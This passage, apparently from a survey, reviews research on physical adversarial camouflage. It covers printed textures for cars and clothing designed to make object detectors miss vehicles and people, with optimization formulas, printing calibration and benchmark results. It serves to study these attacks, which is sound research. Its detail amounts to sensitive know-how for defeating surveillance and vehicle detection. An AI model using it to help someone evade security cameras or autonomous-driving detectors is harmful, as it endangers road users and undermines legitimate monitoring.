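The original training set had no daytime sun below 30 degrees, and two of its four sun heights were below the horizon, where CARLA is dark. The successor paper, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), replaced one of the night settings with a sun at 10 degrees. It also varied the camera positions more and gave the car the dull finish of a printed sticker instead of car paint.

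In the new tests, the average AP@0.5 was 0.233 after training on a single kind of weather, 0.170 after training on the old set of 16, and 0.082 after training on the improved set. Part of the improvement from 0.170 to 0.082 must come from the finish, because the test cars had the same sticker finish as the improved set.

The finish may matter a lot. With the same detectors, ACTIVE's published texture averaged 0.52 in new weather in the first paper but 0.23 in the second, while the plain car's score fell by only 0.10. Other details of the test also changed, so this doesn't prove that the finish was the cause, but it could have contributed because a glossy door, unlike a matte sticker, reflects the sky. Painting and varnishing the pattern might give results closer to those of the first paper.

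### Gradients for every point of the UV map

RAUCA optimized the separate block of colours that the mesh renderer uses for each triangle, then converted the blocks into a printable UV map. The conversion stretched and reshaped the blocks in ways the optimization had not accounted for. Its successor passes gradients through to the UV map and so optimizes the map directly.

Reversing the renderer's existing calculation can leave many points of the UV map without a gradient. If a triangle covers 1,000 map points but its block holds only 64 colours, the old program mixes each colour from the four nearest map points, so at most 256 points affect the picture. At least 744 get no gradient and keep their initial random noise. Zhou and colleagues' program instead goes through all 1,000 map points, shares each point's colour among the eight nearest colours in the block, and divides by the total weight.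 Every map point then receives a gradient, although the triangle still can't show more detail than 64 colours allow.

The plain mesh renderer averaged 0.201 across the six detectors, the one with the lighting network 0.091, and the end-to-end version 0.082. Most of the improvement comes from the lighting. The end-to-end version was very slightly worse against two of the six detectors, so its main advantage is that the designer prints exactly what the optimizer produced. The finished texture scored 0.084 in new weather, and Zhou and colleagues report that it beat the older methods at every camera angle, distance and weather setting they tested.

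Designers can also apply a smoothness loss directly to the UV map. Without this loss, the average score was 0.160, almost twice as high as with it. Giving the loss 10,000 times its usual weight raised the score only to 0.109. At least in this case, a penalty that designers normally add to improve appearance made the attack stronger, perhaps because smooth shapes stay visible through fog and at a distance better than speckle does.

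### How 3D Gaussian splatting draws a car

All these methods need a 3D model of the car and a simulated street. 3D Gaussian splatting can build both from photographs, and AdvTiles uses it for clothing. Software finds points that appear in several photographs, calculates their 3D positions, and puts a soft coloured ellipsoid at each one. It then adjusts the ellipsoids until their renderings match the photographs.

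Each ellipsoid is a Gaussian, densest in the middle and fading outwards:

$$g(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

The centre is at $\mu$, and $\Sigma$ sets the size, stretch and direction. The density is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at one standard deviation from it and 0.01 at three. To draw a picture, the renderer flattens ("splats") each Gaussian into a blurred spot, sorts the spots from near to far, and blends them at each pixel:

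$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th spot and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. Suppose the nearest spot has a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.6, and the one behind it has a brightness of 0.2 and an opacity of 0.5. They contribute 0.48 and 0.04. The remaining fifth of the pixel shows the background, which adds 0.10 if its brightness is 0.5, for a total of 0.62. Brightening the nearer spot by 0.01 brightens the pixel by 0.006, and brightening the farther one by the same amount adds 0.002. Gradients therefore reach the colours as easily as they do in a mesh renderer.

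### Colours that no printer can reproduce

A Gaussian's colour normally depends on the camera's position, which lets the renderer imitate highlights. The renderer stores this dependence as spherical harmonics, a set of standard functions of direction. For example, a Gaussian's brightness could be $0.5+0.3\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the camera's direction and the left. It is then 0.8 from the left, 0.5 from straight ahead and 0.2 from the right. An optimizer that can change both the 0.5 and the 0.3 may produce one pattern for cameras on the left and another for cameras on the right, but ordinary ink can't show different patterns in different directions.

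The Gaussians also don't all lie on the car's surface. One just beneath the door's surface may be visible through a gap between its neighbours from one direction and hidden from another. The optimizer colours it too, though no part of the printed sticker corresponds to it. If the optimizer could also move or stretch the Gaussians, it could change the shape of the car.

*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems. Its method, PGA, reconstructs the car and its surroundings from a few photographs and adds measures to keep the colours consistent between views. A mask limits the changes to the car. Within the mask, gradients pass from the detector through the blending to the Gaussians.

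PGA also makes the background harder during training. For each view, the program first changes the background pixels to make the detector more confident that there is a car, and then changes the camouflage to lower that confidence. With $m$ equal to 1 on the car and $\delta$ for the change to the background $B$, this amounts to

$$\min_T\,\max_{\delta}\;L\big(m\cdot I(T)+(1-m)\cdot(B+\delta)\big)$$

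A pattern that works only in front of one hedge should fail this test, so the optimizer has to find a more general one. However, the car keeps the lighting from the original photographs, so photographs taken on a sunny afternoon can only be used to train a pattern for those conditions.

### R-PGA and light that can change

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, remove this restriction by separating the paint from the light. Each Gaussian gets an albedo (the colour of the surface itself), a roughness, a value for how metallic it is, and a normal, which is the direction it faces. The light comes from an environment map, a picture of the light arriving from all directions. The renderer calculates the light $L_o$ that leaves the surface towards the camera:

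$$L_o(\omega_o)=\int f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

The rendering equation adds up the incoming light $L_i$ from every direction $\omega_i$ in front of the surface. The factor $f_r$ gives the share that the material reflects towards the camera, and $\omega_i\cdot n$ reduces the contribution of light that arrives at a slant. Replacing the environment map changes the lighting from noon to dusk without changing the paint.

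The reconstruction learns all these properties from photographs. During the attack, the optimizer changes only the albedo, which is the same from every viewing direction, so it can no longer produce different patterns for views from the left and right.

Lou and colleagues reconstruct only the car, because separating paint from light failed for whole scenes, whose edges appear in too few photographs. They change the light in the background with an image-translation network trained on 21,600 pairs of CARLA pictures. Red stickers on the car mark the area for the camouflage. In their formula as written, the windows and wheels outside this area come straight from the original photograph, so they would still look sunlit at night.

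They also changed how the program chooses training views. Their loss is the detector's plain confidence, which doesn't emphasize difficult pictures as RAUCA's logarithm does. Instead, they divide the combinations of camera position and light into groups and keep a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After every use, the new score is the average of the old score and the current loss. The program then picks group $i$ with probability

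$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

All scores start at 10, so the method tries every group several times before favouring the hard ones. If the loss is a single confidence between 0 and 1, the hardest group eventually becomes at most 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the easiest. Lou and colleagues prove that this kind of sampling minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss. But with 1,000 groups, the bound could be 6.9 higher than the worst loss, which can't exceed 1, so the proof guarantees very little at these settings. The experiment is more convincing, because removing this sampling raised the average AP@0.5 over six detectors from 0.068 to 0.097. The average was 0.107 without the separate treatment of the background and 0.126 without relighting.

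The main simulator test covered six kinds of weather (dark, fog, golden light, harsh noon, normal and overcast), four distances from 5 to 20 metres, and ten camera pitches from level to directly overhead. That made 4,320 pictures per texture:

| Texture | YOLOv3 | Average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.525 | 0.613 |
| FCA | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.324 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.238 |
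| RAUCA | 0.187 | 0.226 |
| RAUCA, end-to-end | 0.112 | 0.133 |
| PGA | 0.032 | 0.157 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.068 |

YOLOv3 does badly even on the plain car, probably because its training data included few cars in the dark or seen from directly above. The comparison doesn't include a random pattern, so part of each texture's effect may come from having unusual paint in difficult views. Lou and colleagues also found that three earlier methods failed at much the same combinations of direction and pitch, which suggests that the car's shape makes it hard for any texture to work from some views. They report that R-PGA continued to outperform the other methods as the weather, distance, pitch and direction varied.

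The result for end-to-end RAUCA needs some caution. It scored 0.112 against YOLOv3 in Lou and colleagues' test but only 0.012 in its developers' own test in new weather. ACTIVE scored about the same in both, 0.193 and 0.176, so a generally harder test can't explain the difference between RAUCA's two scores. If Lou and colleagues used a different car from the one RAUCA's map was made for, the map would have fitted badly, while ACTIVE's repeating pattern can cover any car.

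### Realism, speed and printing

| Method | Light on the car | Preparation for a new car | Result of the optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | Copied from CARLA | Train the repainting network | A square tile to repeat |
| RAUCA | CARLA, with varied sun and fog | Train the lighting network for a 3D model | Colours for each triangle |
| RAUCA, end-to-end | The same | Briefly retrain the lighting network | A UV map |
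| PGA | As photographed | Take photographs from all round | Coloured Gaussians |
| R-PGA | Changeable | Take photographs with the area marked | Albedo for each Gaussian |

Gaussian splatting should be the most realistic method for a real car on a real street. The simulator results can't confirm this, because Lou and colleagues reconstructed a CARLA car from CARLA pictures to make the comparison fair. R-PGA was physically tested on a toy car, and its relit backgrounds come from a network trained in CARLA, so the method still depends partly on the simulator it is meant to replace.

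The optimization uses a similar number of pictures with either kind of renderer, about 131,000 for end-to-end RAUCA and 160,000 for R-PGA. The preparation differs more. One pass through the training pictures for RAUCA's lighting network originally took two hours. Its successor cut this to nine minutes by rendering the plain cars once in advance and reusing one pair of light maps for all the colours. The 40 passes would then take about 6 hours instead of 80. Starting from a network already trained on other objects reduced the number of passes from 26 to 5 for a small Audi, and from 132 to 24 for an aeroplane.

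The end-to-end UV map is the easiest to print accurately, but it fits only one model of car. DTA's tile fits any car but gives less control over where each part of it ends up. R-PGA needs an extra program to convert the Gaussians into a textured mesh, and the conversion can lose detail that the optimization depended on.

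## Covering a whole vehicle

A car's panels are rigid, so designing a texture for them doesn't require random warps or cloth simulation. But the windows, tyres and lights have to stay unpainted, and the shape of the body panels differs between car models. The same texture also has to work from the front, the side and above, at camera distances from 5 to 40 metres.

### FCA and its four losses

Before FCA, designers either put a pattern on a few panels, as DAS did with the roof, bonnet and doors, or repeated a small pattern over the car, as CAMOU did. In 2021, Wang and colleagues instead optimized one continuous texture for everything except the glass, tyres and lights. They also extended DAS to the whole car, which shows how much coverage matters. Averaged over four detectors, the share of pictures in which the detector correctly found the car was 68% for DAS, 53% for the extended version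 and 31% for FCA. Wider coverage therefore accounts for 15 of the 37 points between DAS and FCA. The rest must come from other changes, such as the loss:

$$L=0.05\,L_{\text{iou}}+L_{\text{obj}}+0.5\,L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so lowering it pushes the predicted box off the car. The second is the objectness score, the third is the probability of the class "car", and the last is a smoothness loss. The first three weights are the defaults from YOLOv3, the detector used to develop FCA.

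Objectness has a large weight but did worst as the only attack term, with a success rate of 46% against YOLOv5 and 50% against Faster R-CNN. Overlap alone reached 91% against YOLOv5 but only 56% against Faster R-CNN, while the full loss scored 88% and 72%. (These rates must come from different pictures or a looser criterion than the detection rates above, because there YOLOv5 still found the FCA car 32% of the time.)

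Wang and colleagues tested FCA by rendering the car on a plain background from all sides, at six elevations and six distances. The success rate against YOLOv5 was at least 93% at 1.5 and 3 metres, between 69% and 92% at 10 metres, and between 88% and 100% at 20 metres. The rate leaves out cars that YOLOv5 missed even in ordinary paint, and there are more of those at long range, so the rise at 20 metres probably doesn't mean that the pattern works better there. For one group of 90 pictures at 15 metres, the rate is 80.85%, which can only be 38 cars out of 47, so YOLOv5 had missed the other 43 in ordinary paint.

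FCA did much worse when other groups tested it. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured YOLOv3's AP@0.5 at 52% on pictures from FCA's own renderer. When they put the same texture on the same model of car in the Unreal game engine, the AP@0.5 rose to 92%, compared with almost 100% for a plain car. They attribute the rise to reflections on the metallic paint, which hid most of the pattern.

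Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, tested published textures with moving cameras in a newer version of Unreal. These are the AP@0.5 values for DETR in clear noon light:

| Camera | Plain car | Random pattern | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Flying over | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Circling close by | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
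| Circling further out | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

FCA clearly beat the random pattern from the front but did worse than it in the flyover and the close circle. RAUCA was the only published texture that beat the random pattern on every path, but it was also much weaker with a moving camera. None of these textures was made to fool DETR, so the change of detector may explain part of the weakness.

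### Why a UV texture fits only one car

UV maps have no standard layout, because whoever builds the model decides how to flatten the panels. The same point on the map might be on the bonnet of an Audi, on the door of a BMW, and in an unused gap for a third car. Even two models of the same car can have different maps. Phute and colleagues tested FCA on an Audi E-Tron, the car it was made for, but still had to rework the car's UV layout before the published textures would fit.

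ACTIVE avoids UV maps by using triplanar mapping, which projects a repeating square pattern onto the car along three axes, like three slide projectors pointing at its front, side and roof. For each pixel, the program takes four steps:

1. It uses the depth image, which records how far away each visible point is, to work out the point's 3D position.
2. It works out the surface normal, the direction the surface faces there.
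3. It picks the axis closest to the normal and ignores the position along that axis.
4. It divides the other two coordinates by the width of the pattern and uses the remainders to look up the colour.

Suppose the pattern is 50 centimetres wide and a point on the door is 1.3 metres along the car and 0.7 metres above the ground. The door faces sideways, so the program ignores the sideways coordinate. Dividing the other two coordinates by 0.5 metres leaves remainders of 0.3 and 0.2 metres, so the point gets the colour found that far across and up the pattern. On the roof, which faces upwards, the program would use the lengthwise and sideways coordinates instead, and the same method works for any make of car.

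On a slanted surface the projection stretches the pattern. If $n$ is the size of the unit normal's component along the chosen axis, the stretch is $1/n$. The largest of the three components is always at least $1/\sqrt3$, so the pattern never becomes more than 1.73 times as long. A visible break can also appear where a curved panel switches from one axis to another.

### ACTIVE on cars it had not been trained on

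Suryanto and colleagues optimized ACTIVE on five cars at once, from a small Citroën to a large Nissan, and randomly shifted and rescaled the pattern so that it would work wherever it starts on the car. Their "stealth loss" is based on the highest score for any class, not just "car", in boxes with an IoU above 0.5, so a car detected as a truck still adds to the loss. The total loss also includes a smoothness term and a penalty for colours that are rare in the background. The colour penalty seems to weaken the attack somewhat, since adding it to the other two losses raised YOLOv3's AP@0.5 from 20% to 28%.

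They then tried the pattern on five other cars in new scenes: a BMW, a small Audi, a Mercedes saloon, a Jeep and a Tesla. These are YOLOv3's AP@0.5 values in per cent, next to those for one of the training cars:

| Pattern | Audi E-Tron | Five unseen cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | 90.7 | 86.0 |
| Random pattern | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Simple camouflage | 60.3 | 60.7 |
| DTA | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| ACTIVE | 19.5 | 22.6 |

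ACTIVE was almost as effective on the new cars. So was DTA, although Suryanto and colleagues had optimized it on the Audi alone. The textures therefore seem to work on new cars mainly because they repeat a small pattern, not because they were trained on several cars. Triplanar mapping did help in other ways. Adding it to a version of DTA's method with the stealth loss lowered YOLOv3's AP@0.5 from 60% to 44%, and adding random changes to the finished pictures lowered it further to 22%.

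With a repeating pattern, the designer can't put one shape on the bonnet and a different one on the door. This may partly explain why the end-to-end version of RAUCA, which uses a UV texture, did better than ACTIVE in later tests.

### Why a distant view changes so little of the paint

In 2025, Liang and colleagues kept the UV map but changed how the optimizer uses the gradients. They identified two problems, and the first is distance.

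Suppose a door takes up 200 by 200 points of the texture and covers 200 by 200 pixels when the camera is 5 metres away. At 15 metres it covers only 67 by 67 pixels. If each pixel takes its colour from a single texture point, the close picture corrects all 40,000 points, but the distant one corrects only about 4,500, or one in nine, leaving a scatter of isolated dots. Another distant picture, taken from a slightly different position, mostly misses those dots.

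Nearest Gradient Calibration fills the gaps. For each point $p$ without a gradient, the program finds the nearest point $q$ that has one and copies it, provided the two are close enough:

$$g(p)=\begin{cases}g(q)&\text{if }\lVert p-q\rVert\le\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example, the sampled points are three apart, so a search radius $\tau$ of 2 would fill every gap. Each distant pixel would then correct a block of about nine points instead of one. Liang and colleagues tried radii from 0 to 16 and found that a middle value worked best. If the radius is too large, the corrections spread to parts of the texture that the camera didn't record.

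### When two views pull in opposite directions

The second problem arises because each step of the optimization combines the gradients from several views. Similar views push the paint in the same direction, so together they count too much, while very different views can cancel each other out. Liang and colleagues sort the views by loss, with the one in which the detector is hardest to fool first. They then remove from each gradient $g_i$ whatever lies along the gradients before it:

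$$g_i^{\perp}=g_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\;g_j^{\perp}$$

The optimizer uses the average of the results.

For a texture with only two points, the gradient might be (2, 0) for a side view and (−1, 1) for a front view, with the side view being the harder one. The plain average is (0.5, 0.5). The new method changes the front view's gradient to (0, 1), so the average becomes (1, 0.5). A small step now lowers the loss from the side twice as fast, but it slightly raises the loss from the front, which the plain average would have left unchanged. The method therefore settles the conflict in favour of the harder view. If the front view later becomes the harder one, the method keeps its gradient unchanged and adjusts the side view's instead.

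Two similar views with gradients of (2, 0) and (2, 0.2) have a plain average of (2, 0.1). The new method gives (1, 0.1), so the direction they share counts only once.

Liang and colleagues optimized a texture for the Audi E-Tron against YOLOv3 and tested it in the CARLA simulator, with a picture every two degrees around the car. These are some of the AP@0.5 values in per cent:

| Camera elevation | Plain car | DTA | ACTIVE | RAUCA | New method |
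|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6 | 76.8 | 65.2 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| 10° | 99.6 | 60.2 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 20° | 99.8 | 82.9 | 37.6 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| 30° | 96.2 | 56.9 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| 60° | 45.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all eight elevations | 90.2 | 54.5 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 2.2 |

The average improvement over RAUCA is 11.03 percentage points. This is the difference between two AP@0.5 values, although the abstract describes it as a gain in attack success rate. The improvement varies with elevation, from 26 points at ground level to zero at 60 degrees, where RAUCA had already reduced AP@0.5 to zero and YOLOv3 often missed even the plain car. Averaged over distances from 5 to 15 metres, the improvement was 13.46 points.

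Filling the gaps helped more than removing the conflicts. With neither change, the average AP@0.5 was 11.8%, already slightly better than RAUCA. Filling the gaps alone lowered it to 3.5%, and removing the conflicts alone lowered it to 8.6%. The two changes together add about 23% to the computing time of each step. The comparison with older methods is less certain, because Liang and colleagues converted every rival texture to a UV map limited to the same paintable area, which may have weakened some of them.

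### Tyres and windows

Most of YOLOv3's remaining detections under the new method were from ground-level views. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which are strong cues for a car and easy to see from low down. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in several textures, which worked well from the front, rear and above but much less well from the side at low elevations. They too attribute this mainly to the larger unpainted area in these views.

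This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it by removing only the wheels in the simulator. Tyres also can't explain everything, since DTA did worse at 20 degrees than at ground level.

Liu and colleagues also point to two weaknesses in the optimization. First, it tends to concentrate the pattern's effect on small areas at the front and rear, which leaves the sides weak. To spread the effect out, they blank out random blocks of the texture during training. Second, while one side of the car is out of view, only the smoothness loss acts on it, which gradually erases the pattern there. They therefore freeze all the paint that is out of view. Their own texture lost the least effectiveness when viewed from the side, which they partly credit to the random blanking.

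### Vehicles from overhead

A study of overhead images comes closer to measuring the effect of unpainted parts. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, wanted to know how much of an attack survives when somebody has to be able to apply it to a real vehicle. They name military camouflage as one possible use. They optimized a single texture for many computer-generated cars and imposed three constraints:

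- The pattern consists of square blocks about 15 centimetres wide, which a person could apply as stickers or paint by hand.
- Windows and other parts that the driver needs stay clear.
- The pattern uses only a few colours. Either the optimizer chooses them, or they are five colours taken from typical backgrounds.

Their success measure also subtracts any cars that the detector finds only after the change. If it found 100 plain cars, then lost 60 of them and gained 5 new ones, the rate is 55%. They tested the textures in the simple renderer used for the optimization and in Blender, which draws light more realistically:

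| Texture | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Blocks | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Clear windows | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks, clear windows, optimizer's colours | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| Blocks, clear windows, fixed colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |

Keeping the windows clear made the camouflage 20 points less effective in one renderer and 26 points less effective in the other. A camera almost directly overhead captures little of the tyres, so unpainted parts matter even where tyres can't be the main cue.

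The coarse blocks barely weaken the camouflage, probably because the designers made it for aerial photographs in which one pixel covers 12.5 centimetres. A block is about one pixel wide in these photographs, so finer detail would not show up. The blocks might weaken the camouflage more at street level, where the camera is much closer.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that more practical textures are less effective. The evidence supports this for clear windows but is mixed for fixed colours. Switching to fixed colours lowered the rate from 68% to 13% in the simple renderer but made almost no difference in Blender. The detectors were trained on images from the simple renderer and were less reliable on Blender's, which would also explain why random blocks did better there. The most practical texture still beat random blocks by 24 points in Blender, even though the random blocks also covered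 the windows. All these results come from simulation.

### A van, a sports car and a half-hidden car

"Universal" has at least two meanings in this literature. Suryanto and colleagues use it mainly for a pattern that works on any vehicle, whereas Liu and colleagues use it for one that works against many detectors. Liu and colleagues optimize their pattern for a single 3D model, so it may not fit a different car.

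A delivery van should suit a repeating pattern well. Its sides are large and flat, so triplanar mapping barely distorts the pattern, and it has few windows at the back. The class label is a bigger problem, because many detectors have classes for cars, trucks and buses but none for vans. A texture like FCA, which lowers no class score except "car", could leave the van confidently detected as a truck. ACTIVE's stealth loss covers all the classes. Suryanto and colleagues also tested the ACTIVE pattern on a truck and a Volkswagen bus, and report that it weakened detection more than the other textures did. These results are reasonable evidence for vans, though they come only from a simulator.

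A low sports car is harder. Two wheels that together cover 0.7 square metres would take up 7% of the side of a van measuring 10 square metres, but 18% of the side of a sports car measuring 4. If tyres are as strong a cue as Liang and colleagues think, the same pattern should work less well on the sports car from the side. Its curved panels would also stretch the pattern more and cause more breaks between the three projections. ACTIVE's training cars included a Mercedes coupé and a Dodge Charger, but none of the five unseen cars was a low sports car, so the good average for those five is weak evidence of how well the pattern would work on one.

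On a half-hidden car, a visible square metre of door is enough to show a whole copy of a pattern that repeats every 50 centimetres. A continuous texture like FCA does not repeat, but it still often worked when Wang and colleagues tested it on partly hidden cars against YOLOv5. At 1.5 and 3 metres it succeeded at least 92% of the time, however much of the car was hidden. At 5 and 10 metres the rate was about 62% when up to 30% of the body was hidden, and between 73% and 79% when more was. The rate probably rose because YOLOv5 already detected mostly hidden cars with less confidence, so almost any change to the paint could make it miss them. The test did not include a random pattern to check this.

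Which half of the car is hidden should also matter. A low wall in front of the car hides the tyres but leaves the painted doors and roof partly in view, which should help the texture fool the detector. A lorry parked across the front half hides much of the paint but leaves a rear wheel, a window and a tail light for the detector to recognize.

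## Tests of printed clothing indoors and outdoors

A shirt costs little to print and sew, so several groups have filmed people wearing the ones they made. Most tests of whole-vehicle textures take place in simulators because covering a real car is expensive.

### Where a printed shirt differs from its rendering

A garment on film differs from its rendering in at least five ways:

- Ink on fabric can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Black often comes out as dark grey and strong colours look duller, so neighbouring patches differ less than the designer intended.
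- The camera adjusts exposure, colour balance and sharpness by itself, then compresses the video.
- Real places have coloured lamps, hard shadows and bright windows behind the wearer.
- A 3D figure has one build, but a real wearer may be broader or shorter, or may slouch, which stretches the print in some places and leaves it slack in others.
- People don't stay at the distances the designer chose.

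Darkness adds a further problem, because many security cameras switch to infrared lamps at night. Many textile dyes reflect near-infrared light about equally well, so a print with strong contrast by day may almost vanish. (A thermal camera records heat, so clothing has to use other materials to affect it.)

### AdvCaT's 729 printed colours

Hu and colleagues measured how ink and fabric would change AdvCaT's colours, an idea they took from Xu and colleagues. They combined nine levels each of red, green and blue into 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 colours, printed them all on a piece of cloth and photographed it. This gave them 729 pairs, each consisting of a digital colour and the colour that a camera recorded from the cloth. They then fitted a formula that predicts the second from the first:

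$$y_i=\sum_{a_1+a_2+a_3\le 6}w^{i}_{a_1a_2a_3}\,R^{a_1}G^{a_2}B^{a_3}$$

Here $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the digital values, $y_i$ is the recorded red, green or blue, and the exponents are whole numbers that add up to at most six. That gives 84 terms for each recorded value, including products such as $R^2G$. The products help because a printer mixes its inks for the colour as a whole, so changing only the digital blue can also change the recorded red.

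Hu and colleagues chose the degree by fitting the formula to a random half of the colours and measuring its error on the other half, averaged over 20 random splits. The error was smallest at around degree six. A degree-one formula has only four terms, too few to model how ink behaves. A degree-ten formula would have 286 terms for about 364 colours and would start to fit the noise in the photograph.

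The optimizer can then work with the colours that the cloth will have. If digital brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1 print as 0.7 and 0.2, the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, and the optimizer has to find an arrangement that works with the smaller difference. The formula is more useful for textures whose colours can change freely than for a fixed palette like AdvCaT's, because a designer could print and measure those few colours.

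However, the photograph records the combined effects of the ink, the lighting and the camera. If someone photographs the palette under a warm lamp, the predicted colours will be too orange for daylight. The renderer then adds simulated light to colours that already include real light, unless the designer corrects for this.

### What the camera does to a print

If a bright window behind the wearer makes the camera halve its exposure, the difference in brightness between neighbouring patches also halves. Compression affects colour more than brightness, because most video formats store a brightness value for every pixel but only one colour value for each two-by-two block of pixels. If a print relies on red and green dots of equal brightness, each one pixel wide in the picture, the video will show a uniform brown.

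Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) took up the camera's role in *Revisiting adversarial patches for designing camera-agnostic attacks against person detection*. A camera-agnostic pattern should work whichever camera films it. One way to design such a pattern is to include the camera's processing in the optimization. If $F_k$ stands for that processing with settings $k$, the designer can solve

$$\min_T\,\max_k\;s\big(F_k(I(T))\big)$$

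The program searches for the settings that make the detector most confident, then changes the pattern to lower that confidence, much as PGA does with backgrounds. The processing has to be differentiable, and a neural network trained to imitate a camera would meet this requirement. Ordinary Expectation over Transformation (EoT) would average over the settings instead, which is easier, but the detector might still find the wearer in images from one common type of camera.

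### From pasted patches to worn clothes

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2020), Wu, Lim, Davis and Goldstein compared digital patches, printed posters and worn clothes. The news report *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* describes the best-known result, a sweater made by the team from the University of Maryland and Facebook AI. The team says such a pattern has to fool the detector on all of the thousands of possible boxes.

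Testing a pattern as a digital patch, then as a poster, then as clothing helps to locate the cause of a failure. The digital patch involves no printing. The poster adds the effects of ink, light and camera but stays flat, and clothing adds folds and the shape of the body. A pattern that works on a poster but fails on a sweater therefore probably fails because of the cloth or the body, not the ink.

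Later clothing papers mostly compare only digital and worn versions, so they show the total loss in attack success but not what caused it. Success fell by 17 points for Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, 13 for AdvCaT and between 8 and 9 for Zhou and colleagues' outfit. These losses aren't directly comparable because the groups used different detectors and filming conditions.

### Three actors turning in front of a camera

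To test AdvCaT, Hu and colleagues asked three actors to turn slowly in a full circle, 3 metres from a camera that stood 1.55 metres above the ground. They filmed each actor once indoors and once outdoors in each garment, took 32 frames from every video and drew the true boxes by hand. That made 192 frames per garment, half of them outdoors. These are the success rates against Faster R-CNN, with an IoU threshold of 0.1 and a confidence threshold of 0.5:

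| Garment | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AdvCaT | 86.46% | 85.42% |

The two AdvCaT rates correspond to 83 and 82 of 96 frames. The similar rates are encouraging, but each comes from only three videos, and a test on one day can't cover low sun, rain and street lighting.

The actors were 25 to 27 years old and 175 to 178 centimetres tall, so the test included little variety in height. In renderings, the pattern also worked on a 3D figure that Hu and colleagues had not used in training, so it is less likely to fail on people with other builds.

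The camera's height may matter more. A security camera mounted 3 metres up and 3 metres away looks down at the wearer's chest at about 30 degrees. In renderings from that elevation, Wang and colleagues found that AdvCaT evaded YOLOv5 15.1% of the time, slightly less often than random camouflage at 16.4%. This doesn't show that the real garment would fail against Faster R-CNN, a different detector, but the test filmed from chest height doesn't rule out failure when the camera is higher.

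Hu and colleagues also varied the distance and report that the success rate stayed above 61.5% within 4 metres. A rate close to 61.5% would be about 24 points below the result at 3 metres, so even a small change of distance may matter. Four metres covers a shop entrance or a corridor, but most people in a station forecourt are further from the camera.

### What the AdvTiles test leaves unstated

Wang and colleagues filmed people wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, indoors and outdoors. They report that AdvTiles evaded detection more than 90% of the time from most viewing angles, that AdvCaT's evasion rate varied greatly with the angle, and that ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

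The main paper doesn't state which detector was used for this test, how many people wore the clothes, how many frames were counted, how far away the camera was, or what confidence and IoU thresholds were used. The number of frames alone greatly affects the uncertainty in the measured rate. If the detector missed the wearer in 18 of 20 independent frames, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the range would be 85% to 94%.

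Wang and colleagues also identify the clothes in their photographs inconsistently. From left to right, the caption lists AdvCaT, AdvTiles and ordinary camouflage, but the text lists AdvTiles first and AdvCaT second. A reader therefore can't be sure from the labels which garment made the detector miss its wearer.

In the rendered tests by angle, random camouflage evaded YOLOv5 in 14% to 49% of images, compared with almost none on film. The filmed scenes were therefore probably easier for the detector than the renderings, which included rain, dusk and night. AdvTiles' 90% success rate on film is more impressive against that low baseline, but it doesn't show how the real clothes would perform in bad weather. The main paper gives success rates by distance, from 3 to 9 metres, only for renderings.

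### How much the scene matters

Filming in only one room and one outdoor place doesn't show how much the result depends on those places. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) studied this question only for flat patches on rigid objects. Their figures don't apply to shirts, which bend, but a clothing test could use the same idea.

They photograph a real scene from many directions, reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting and attach the patch to an object in the reconstruction. They can then render the scene from new camera positions. Instead of a single success rate, they measure an "operational envelope", the set of views in which the attack works:

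$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta : S(\theta)=1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and zoom, $\Theta$ contains all the views under consideration, and $S$ is 1 when the attack succeeds.

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per scene. The patches were meant to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. For comparison, they also pasted the patch digitally onto each view, as many designers do during EoT. These are some of the success rates in per cent:

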